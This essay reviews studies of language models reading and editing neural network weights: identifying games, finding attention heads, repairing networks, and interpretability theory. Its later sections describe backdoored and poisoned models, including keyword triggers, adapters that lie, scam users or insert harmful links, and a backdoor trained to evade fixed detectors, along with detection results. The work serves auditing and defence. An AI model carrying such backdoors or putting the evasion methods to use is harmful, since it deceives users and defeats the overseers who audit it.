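The Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues had agents translate into Python was easy to read because a language model had written it. They were repeating experiments from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026), which also covered networks trained in the ordinary way. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of four networks that had learned simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Astra identified all four games, with 99 per cent confidence for Breakout. Takehi and colleagues also had it repair networks and write new ones, and they call all of this weight-space programming.

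The prompt for the games, which Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reproduces, ruled out running code or using a calculator. Other tests in the post had looser rules. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that the post presented quite different techniques as one ability. The tests of reading differed as follows:

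| Task | Weights | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | None | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Find the copying heads in a small language model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 models |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million each | Python | 0 of 4 |
| The same | 270 million each | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |

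Every test on a language model used Python. In the post's best-known result, Astra edited the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, but it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal points out that engineers analyse and modify weights with code all the time. Access to Python matters here because it lets a model apply any published method of analysis, whereas a model without tools has to work from the numbers in front of it.

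### The game board in the first layer

The four games use a 10 × 10 grid, with five inputs per square for things such as the player, moving objects and rewards. That makes 500 inputs, each connected to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer. The prompt also gave Astra the meaning of each input.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed how much one can learn from this layer alone. Three lines of Python calculate

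√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

for the 32 weights of each input, and plotting the results gives a heatmap of the board. The player's squares form a row along the bottom in Breakout, a column in Pong and a maze in Pac-Man. Goworek and colleagues explain why. If an object never appears on a square, the corresponding input is always zero, so training doesn't adjust its weights and they stay close to their small starting values. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from the heatmaps. Doing the equivalent without a calculator is impressive arithmetic, but the heatmap ignores the later layers completely, so naming the game doesn't require following the network's computation.

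When Goworek and colleagues repeated the test, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. Both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, which shows that the models were using the weights and not just guessing popular games. But shuffling destroys the picture of the board as well as the computation, so this control doesn't show which of these the models relied on.

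The team therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original test. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. In another, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and fires up or down. Astra recovered the layout in all nine attempts. It correctly identified which six of the nine holes an earlier Whac-A-Mole network used.

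Astra mostly failed to identify how the games work. It concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, and it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. Some of these errors may not be failures of reading, since a network can dodge bullets without representing what fired them. In one of three attempts at the shooting game, however, Astra inferred with 64 per cent confidence that the "up" and "down" actions fired shots, because they had strong weights even though the player never left the middle row.

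Single successes can be misleading in these tests. Willison ran a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop, and it named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in one attempt each. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts on the four games, and in 17 of 116 attempts on shuffled weights. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, usually with high confidence.

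### Familiar answers

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks whose inputs are the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory rather than a grid. Each game stores information such as the ball's position at its own addresses. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. For Freeway, it noticed that the upward actions had positive biases. For Breakout and Pong, it found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to memory maps it remembered.

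That is much like identifying AES from its S-box, and both methods depend on recognizing a known pattern. Claude also found the important bytes in the Ms. Pac-Man network, but it did not recall a map that matched them, and all five of its answers were wrong.

Claude also relied heavily on the number of inputs and outputs. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and actions so that all four had the same shape. This shape accidentally matched one of the tasks, LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second version accidentally matched the shape of a different benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. Claude was right in the other seven, the only ones in which it noticed that some inputs were unused. In one, it reasoned that training would have left the weights of unused inputs in their original arrangement,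 counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and correctly named Acrobot.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, distinguished the structure Claude found in the weights from the meaning Claude assigned to that structure. The study used image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave Claude no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Claude recognised the dataset, partly because the output weights for the four vehicle classes resemble one another and differ from those for the six animal classes.

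Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which doesn't affect what the network computes. Claude found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 now belonged together, but it interpreted them by CIFAR-10's standard order:

| Output | Actual class | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. If it had followed the features from the picture to the output, the order should not have mattered.

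Claude made similar mistakes with unfamiliar datasets. It mistook networks trained on Japanese characters for ones trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and networks trained on photos of fast food for ones trained on CIFAR-10. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. Claude correctly linked a green feature in this network to output 4, but called that output "frog" when it was "trees".

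Its local calculations were often good. Given a network whose training had stopped after three updates, it used the normalisation layers to work out that there had been about three. These layers keep a running estimate of variance, which starts at 1. Each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value and adds 10 per cent of the newly measured variance, so where the measured variance is close to zero, three updates leave an estimate of about 0.9³ = 0.729.

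Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets and did not trace the computation. Claude's mistakes fit this conclusion well, and it reported skipping most of the middle layers. But Ahmed ran most tests only once and never asked Claude to calculate the output for a particular input, which would have tested tracing directly. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply.

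### Copying heads, with Python

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to find copying heads in three small language models whose input and output layers they had removed. Astra could analyse the weights in Python but not run the models. It multiplied the heads' weight matrices together, the method Elhage and colleagues published for finding induction heads, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's lists exactly matched the heads that copied when the team ran the models.

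Astra had very probably read about the method, so this result is weak evidence that it can invent ways of analysing a network. It is better evidence that a language model can do a signature search by itself, because Astra made its predictions from the weights and the team could check them against the network's behaviour.

Kundu repeated this test with Claude on three new models. Each had 24 heads, one of which was an induction head by the usual behavioural test. Claude named that head in all 15 attempts. In the model trained on Python code, it usually named three others as well, so only one in four of the heads it named passed the behavioural threshold. It also never found that model's strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first. When asked what language the training text was in, it answered "English" all 15 times, even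 for the models trained on Python and on Japanese written in Roman letters.

Both studies tried the same approach on larger models, asking which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M tended to agree with the user. Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but Claude was right in all six of its attempts. Claude looked for heads that copy answer labels such as "A" and "B", using the model's vocabulary and embedding matrix, which Kundu had supplied and Astra may not have had. Claude's six attempts covered only three pairs of models, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. The heads Claude named without seeing attention patterns all failed Kundu's test of whether they attended to the user's suggestion, while those it named after seeing the patterns all passed.

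A successful repair does not show that a language model has understood a network's weights. Kundu gave Claude a network that was supposed to drive a car up a hill but always pushed right and never reached the top. In five attempts, Claude's edits raised the network's success rate to between 99.9 and 100 per cent. The edits inserted a textbook rule, "push in the direction the car is already moving", which overrode the trained neurons. Such a repair requires some understanding of the task but very little of the trained network.

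Astra traced Qwen3.5-0.8B's tendency to repeat itself to one direction that two MLP layers write to the residual stream, and removed that direction. Claude raised the model's mathematics score to between 51 and 58 per cent by changing only the output stage. About a third of that gain came from an edit that made word choice more random. Because these very different edits helped about equally, an improved score can't show that either diagnosis was complete.

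Newer models also draw on known techniques when they write weights. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set the 5,994 weights of a digit classifier without training or automatic search. Fable 5.2 did considerably better than Opus 5.5, using the kind of hand-designed features researchers relied on before deep learning.

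### Following a computation without familiar clues

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, designed a test in which remembered datasets would not help. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted an unusual relationship in the data. In one case, the risk rose only when two made-up laboratory values, u and v, were both high. The planted effect on the log-odds of death was

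1.6 × g(u) × g(v), where g(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(u − 5))).

Astra had to write a formula that reproduced the network's predictions. To check whether a formula f contained the relationship, Liu and Yang calculated

f(8, 8) − f(8, 2) − f(2, 8) + f(2, 2),

with the other inputs held fixed. The planted effect gives about 1.58, while two effects that simply add up give 0. They counted the relationship as found if the formula's value had the right sign and was at least half the network's. The table shows how often Astra succeeded:

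| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 3 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without tools, Astra could follow the computation in very small networks. On some with 105 weights, its formulas explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the predictions. Liu and Yang also rewrote two of these networks by reordering the neurons and reversing the signs of the weights into and out of half of them. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the sign changes cancel and each neuron's contribution stays the same. Astra found the same relationships in the rewritten networks, with almost the same strengths. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, read the 105-weight networks about as well in a smaller test.

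At 3,457 weights, the calculation became too long. In its failed attempts, Astra calculated the network's slopes at one typical patient and used them to make a linear approximation. The slopes were correct, but a linear approximation adds the effects of the inputs separately, so it gives 0 in the test above and misses the relationship.

With a calculator, Astra no longer had this limit. It found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts on networks that had one, and reported none in the 21 attempts on networks that didn't. But it did just as well when it could see only the network's predictions, so these results aren't evidence that it was reading the weights, let alone following the network's steps.

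Liu and Yang also audited a network that underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six attempts. An ordinary search program found women farmers over 70 in less than a second, although Liu and Yang had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

These results suggest that language models can trace a computation by hand through perhaps a few hundred to a thousand weights. In larger networks, without tools, they mostly read local structure and interpret it using familiar examples. With code, they can apply known methods to much larger networks, but each method depends on assumptions, such as the one Claude made about previous-token heads.

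### Weight Oracles

In Liu and Yang's networks, predictions were enough to reveal the unusual behaviour because it affected many ordinary patients. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the hidden behaviour, so there is more reason to inspect the weights.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (October 2026) trained a language model specifically to read raw weights. They started from Qwen 2.5 3B and gave it weights as vectors instead of text. A learned layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which the model processes like a token. A separate learned vector identifies the matrix that the row came from. The networks it reads are one-layer transformers with two heads and about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings.

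Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the language model could simulate such a network. It learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, but not to run a whole MLP layer in one step. Its accuracy stayed at 45 per cent, the score one can get by ignoring the layer's weights and using only the input that the residual stream carries past them. So the team divided the simulation into smaller steps. The language model does five matrix multiplications, one at a time, and ordinary code handles the remaining operations and passes each result to the next step. This simulation gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time on new networks.

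That shows the language model can extract usable numbers from the weights. It isn't evidence that the model can work out a network's algorithm, because the code already contains the order of the steps.

The team then trained a second version to answer questions such as whether a network has inactive neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention layer. The training networks had ten kinds of harmless abnormality but no backdoors. To score a new network, the team asked the model 13 questions about it and added up how much higher the suspicious answers scored than the normal ones. For one network with a backdoor, "yes" scored 10.5 and "no" 5.1 on the question about an input-specific shortcut, which added 5.4 to the total.

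They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored networks score 5 and 2, and two clean ones score 3 and 1, the backdoored network scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

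The oracle achieved 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token of the input and the backdoor had a strong effect on the weights. On a mixture of four types, it achieved 0.81. The table compares it with two fixed formulas, one based on the overall size of the weights and the other on the matrices that control what the attention heads copy:

| Type of backdoor | Overall size | Attention formula | Oracle |
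|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to look normal to fixed formulas | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weakly trained | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention formula works well when the backdoor has to carry information from the first position to the last, because this strengthens the matrices the formula measures. When the trigger is in the last position, the network can largely bypass attention, and the formula does little better than chance. The oracle is less specialised, but its advantage on the first type is uncertain because Kabra and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.752 for the attention formula on that type and do not explain why the table gives 0.93.

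The oracle's training included no backdoors, but it did include a harmless abnormality that was very similar. This abnormality came from training a network to give a certain answer whenever a certain token appeared in any position, while the backdoors required the trigger to be in the first position.

The oracle seems to detect side effects of backdoors rather than the computation that carries them out. The team started the oracle's training from the weights already trained to simulate networks. If detection depended on following the computation, this should have helped generally. It raised the AUROC for first-position triggers from 0.89 to 0.97, but lowered it for weakly trained backdoors from 0.77 to 0.50 and for the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73.

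The oracle caught 94 per cent of first-position backdoors at a setting that also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If ten networks in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the oracle would catch about nine of them and flag 198 clean networks.

### Audits of language models

Goworek and colleagues tried a similar audit on language models with 190 million weights, using Astra without special training. They poisoned the models so that a keyword would make them write gibberish. Astra could read the weight files but not run code, and had to identify which of two models was poisoned.

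Astra was right in all ten attempts when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training. In the poisoned model, the embeddings of certain rare tokens had changed during training, while in the clean model they still looked random. Astra correctly took this as a sign of poisoning but concluded that these tokens were the trigger. They more likely came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary.

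When the team instead poisoned a finished model with a little extra training, Astra was right seven times out of ten, a score that guessing would match or beat 17 per cent of the time. Astra's explanation, that the model had learned to stop writing early, was wrong.

The team also made four small add-ons, called adapters, that changed the behaviour of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two were harmless, such as one that made the model explain things as if to a child, and two made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 attempts. Random guessing would do that well about 1 per cent of the time, but the attempts weren't fully independent because they reused the same four adapters. Astra never identified what the malicious adapters did.

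It did no better than chance when the malicious adapter was a backdoor that inserted harmful links or refused to help after a keyword. It chose correctly in 13 of 32 attempts, and in 17 of 32 when allowed to reason for longer. It did not identify the keyword or the hidden behaviour in any of these 64 attempts.

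## Why a match in weights is hard to find and easy to imagine

The networks that Liu and Yang rewrote made the same predictions as the originals, but comparing the weights number by number would have shown little similarity.

### Different weights, same function

The two-neuron network for the absolute difference between a and b works equally well with any of these weights:

| Version | First neuron: weights for a, b | Second neuron: weights for a, b | Outgoing weights |
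|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| First neuron rescaled | 4, −4 | −1, 1 | 0.25, 1 |

With a = 5 and b = 3, the rescaled neuron computes ReLU(20 − 12) = 8, which its outgoing weight scales down to 2, the right answer. Any positive factor c would work in place of 4, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Changes like these, which alter the weights but not the function the network computes, are called symmetries. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering neurons works with any activation function, while rescaling them fails with functions such as tanh.

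A weight signature should therefore use quantities that these changes don't affect. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives the same two pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in some order, for every row of the table. The sum of these pairs, which is the product of the two weight matrices, is also unchanged. But here that sum is (0, 0), the same as for a network that always outputs zero, so it can't be used to identify the algorithm.

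Products work better for attention heads, because the query and key matrices have no ReLU between them. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and cancelling the change in the other leaves the combined QK matrix the same. A similar change is possible in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one can transform all of a model's word embeddings, undo the transformation in the weights that read them, and get an identical model. This change of coordinates doesn't affect the eigenvalues of an OV matrix. Rotating the embeddings of a modular-addition network doesn't change its spectrum, because a rotation mixes the values stored for each number but preserves the total power at each frequency. No symmetry changes the outputs or attention patterns, since they depend only on what the network does with its inputs.

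One could also give each ReLU layer a normal form, as Lestringant and colleagues did for code, by scaling every neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and then sorting the neurons. This removes the two symmetries in the table. However, constant folding reduces two compilers' versions of a constant to exactly the same number, while two training runs might produce weights of 1.02 and 0.97, and a difference that small can change the sorting order. A wider network can also split one neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, and scaling and sorting would not merge the copies.

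Weight-matching methods look for the order of one network's neurons that best matches another's. They measure the similarity between every pair of neurons across the two networks and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. A standard algorithm can do this for a single layer without trying every pairing. Reordering one layer changes the order of the next layer's inputs, so the method has to go through a deep network several times. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a hypothesis that, after suitable reordering, every point on the straight line between the weights of two good networks is also a good network. Even if that is true, matching requires a reference network with similar neurons. Modular-addition networks from different training runs use different frequencies, and no reordering will turn a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 35.

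Researchers can also build detectors that ignore the order of the neurons by design. Such a detector treats a network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. It updates each node by adding up information from its neighbours, and the sum is the same in any order. A language model that reads weights as a list has to learn from examples that the order doesn't matter.

### Three features in two dimensions

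Superposition causes a different problem. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry in that feature's direction, adds the results (a dot product), and applies a ReLU.

| Active features | Activations | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
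|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer stores any one feature perfectly, but two features weaken each other and three cancel out. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

A fixed template that looks for a single neuron storing A would find none, because the first neuron responds to all three features. A template for the direction (1, 0) would miss A if the network had rotated the triangle by 30 degrees, which moves A to (0.87, 0.5). Rotation doesn't change the dot products between features, but they depend on the training data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most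 important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it arranged all five in a pentagon. The dot product between two stored features is 0 or −1 in the pairs, and about 0.31 or −0.81 in the pentagon.

Interference also creates misleading connections. If a later neuron reads A with the weights (1, 0), its effective connection to B is −0.5, even if B is irrelevant to what that neuron computes. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole model instead of its behaviour on one example. For a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers measured them in a trained transformer by deleting connections one at a time and recording how the model's error changed.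 Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. A scan that keeps only the largest weights can therefore miss an important circuit and report a connection that makes the model worse.

Removing all interference isn't safe either. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a model that stores rock, paper and scissors in one plane and heads and tails along a separate line. The overlaps within each group reflect how the options are related, and treating all five as independent would lose that information.

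### Testing a match by swapping values

Symmetries and superposition are both reasons to use more flexible comparisons, which can detect an algorithm in any coordinates. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a comparison counts as a match. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to a place in the network, replaces the value at that place with the value from another input, and makes the same change in the algorithm. In an exact match, the outputs of the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs.

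Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes

B₁ = "the first pair matches" and B₂ = "the second pair matches",

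and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Their hand-built network begins with two copies of the absolute-difference network above, so B₁ is true when the first two neurons are both zero.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the answer is yes. For 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match, and the first two neurons hold 1 and 0. Copying these two values into the run on 1, 1, 0, 0 should change its answer to no, and it does.

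In a network trained on this task, no set of neurons corresponded to B₁ or B₂, but a rotation of a layer's activations revealed both. Distributed alignment search finds this rotation. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the activations from both runs, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights fixed, so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect.

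### Many explanations for one network

A successful test doesn't show that the match is unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) and (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

When a and b are both 1, the expressions in brackets are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second.

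The network was small enough for the team to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates. They then worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different mappings in total.

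As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons.

The circuit figures make the problem look worse than it is in practice. The test accepted any circuit with the right outputs and, unlike a test of completeness, didn't check whether the rest of the network mattered. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the little noise the team added, so wrong explanations have few chances to fail. An accidental match with all the intermediate values of MD5 would be far less likely. But the 159 mappings passed a test with swapped values, so passing that kind of test doesn't guarantee a unique answer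 either.

### When the mapping does the work

A flexible mapping can also find variables that a system never computes. Geiger and colleagues describe a second program for the same task that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer in a single step. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but one can recover that value by checking whether its two variables are equal. A mapping that includes this check will make the program look like the first algorithm.

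Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, almost any network that solves a task matches almost any algorithm for it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables. The mapping can then act like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would output after a swap, and moves the activations to a state that produces that output.

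The experiments were more worrying because they used mappings that a computer could actually learn. They tested several Pythia language models on choosing between names like Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar false alarm. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions. The error came from running many statistical tests without correcting for chance. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This is like running a cryptographic scanner on programs that contain no cryptography,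 and it would have exposed the perfect match in the random Pythia models.

### Limiting the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings, or only rotations. Some evidence supports this restriction. As a Pythia model learned the names task, the score of a linear mapping rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, while the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. But some networks store information non-linearly, and a search limited to linear mappings would miss it.

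Geiger and colleagues accept that, without limits on the mapping, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what happens on new inputs. If the algorithm above explains how a child compares pairs of shapes, it should also explain how the child compares pairs of arrows. The flexible mappings fail this kind of test. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping no longer worked when they tested it on names that weren't used in training. Testing on new inputs is therefore a better safeguard than restricting the mappings, although researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be.

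Using only linear mappings does not rule out false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". They found it in Pythia 1B with a linear mapping.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose one direction in a layer records gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another controls the verb, with "are" appearing only above 0.5. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and both lead to "is". Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate along the diagonal. Putting the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

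(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),

and the verb becomes "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −1), which leads to "is", as the false rule predicts. The mapping has passed the test by connecting two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes.

The team found the same pattern in a more plausible case, the carry in two-digit addition. Rotations had failed to locate the carry reliably in Llama-3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping did much better. When the team deleted the two dimensions this mapping had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. This doesn't rule out the carrying algorithm, because Llama may have compensated for the loss or may store the carry in some other form. But it shows that controlling an answer from some place in a network is poor evidence that the network normally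 computes the answer there. Researchers should also check whether removing the supposed variable harms performance.

### Limits in principle

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general method can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program computes MD5, or whether its input-output behaviour has any other non-trivial property. A tool can still succeed on many programs, or answer "don't know" for the difficult ones.

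Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A network with a maximum input length and numbers of fixed precision has finitely many inputs, so one could in principle test them all. In practice there are usually too many. The Jane Street network accepts about 10¹⁰⁹ different texts, even counting only those made of characters on an English keyboard. The theorem is about what a program computes, not how, so it doesn't directly cover whether a network follows a particular algorithm's steps.

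Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, is more relevant. The 32,923 edges that ACDC tests in GPT-2 small have 2³²⁹²³ possible subsets, a number with 9,911 digits. A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since matching neurons between two layers also involves a vast number of candidates but can be solved quickly. But Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, whose work Méloux and colleagues cite, proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even for simple networks.

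Checking an explanation of a network can be hard even when the explanation is simple. Using the formulas for AND and NOT in the Jane Street network, anyone can turn a logical formula into a ReLU network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone proposes the simplest possible explanation, that the network always outputs 0. Checking this for every input means deciding whether any input makes the formula true, which is the problem that SAT solvers try to solve. No known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

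These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to search. Methods like ACDC avoid the problem by accepting approximate circuits and testing them on a sample of prompts. The difficulty of the search seems largely separate from whether explanations are unique, since a hard search can have a single answer, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that the difficulty might mean explanations can't be unique. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can also make the search hard on purpose by hiding what a function does from every efficient test.
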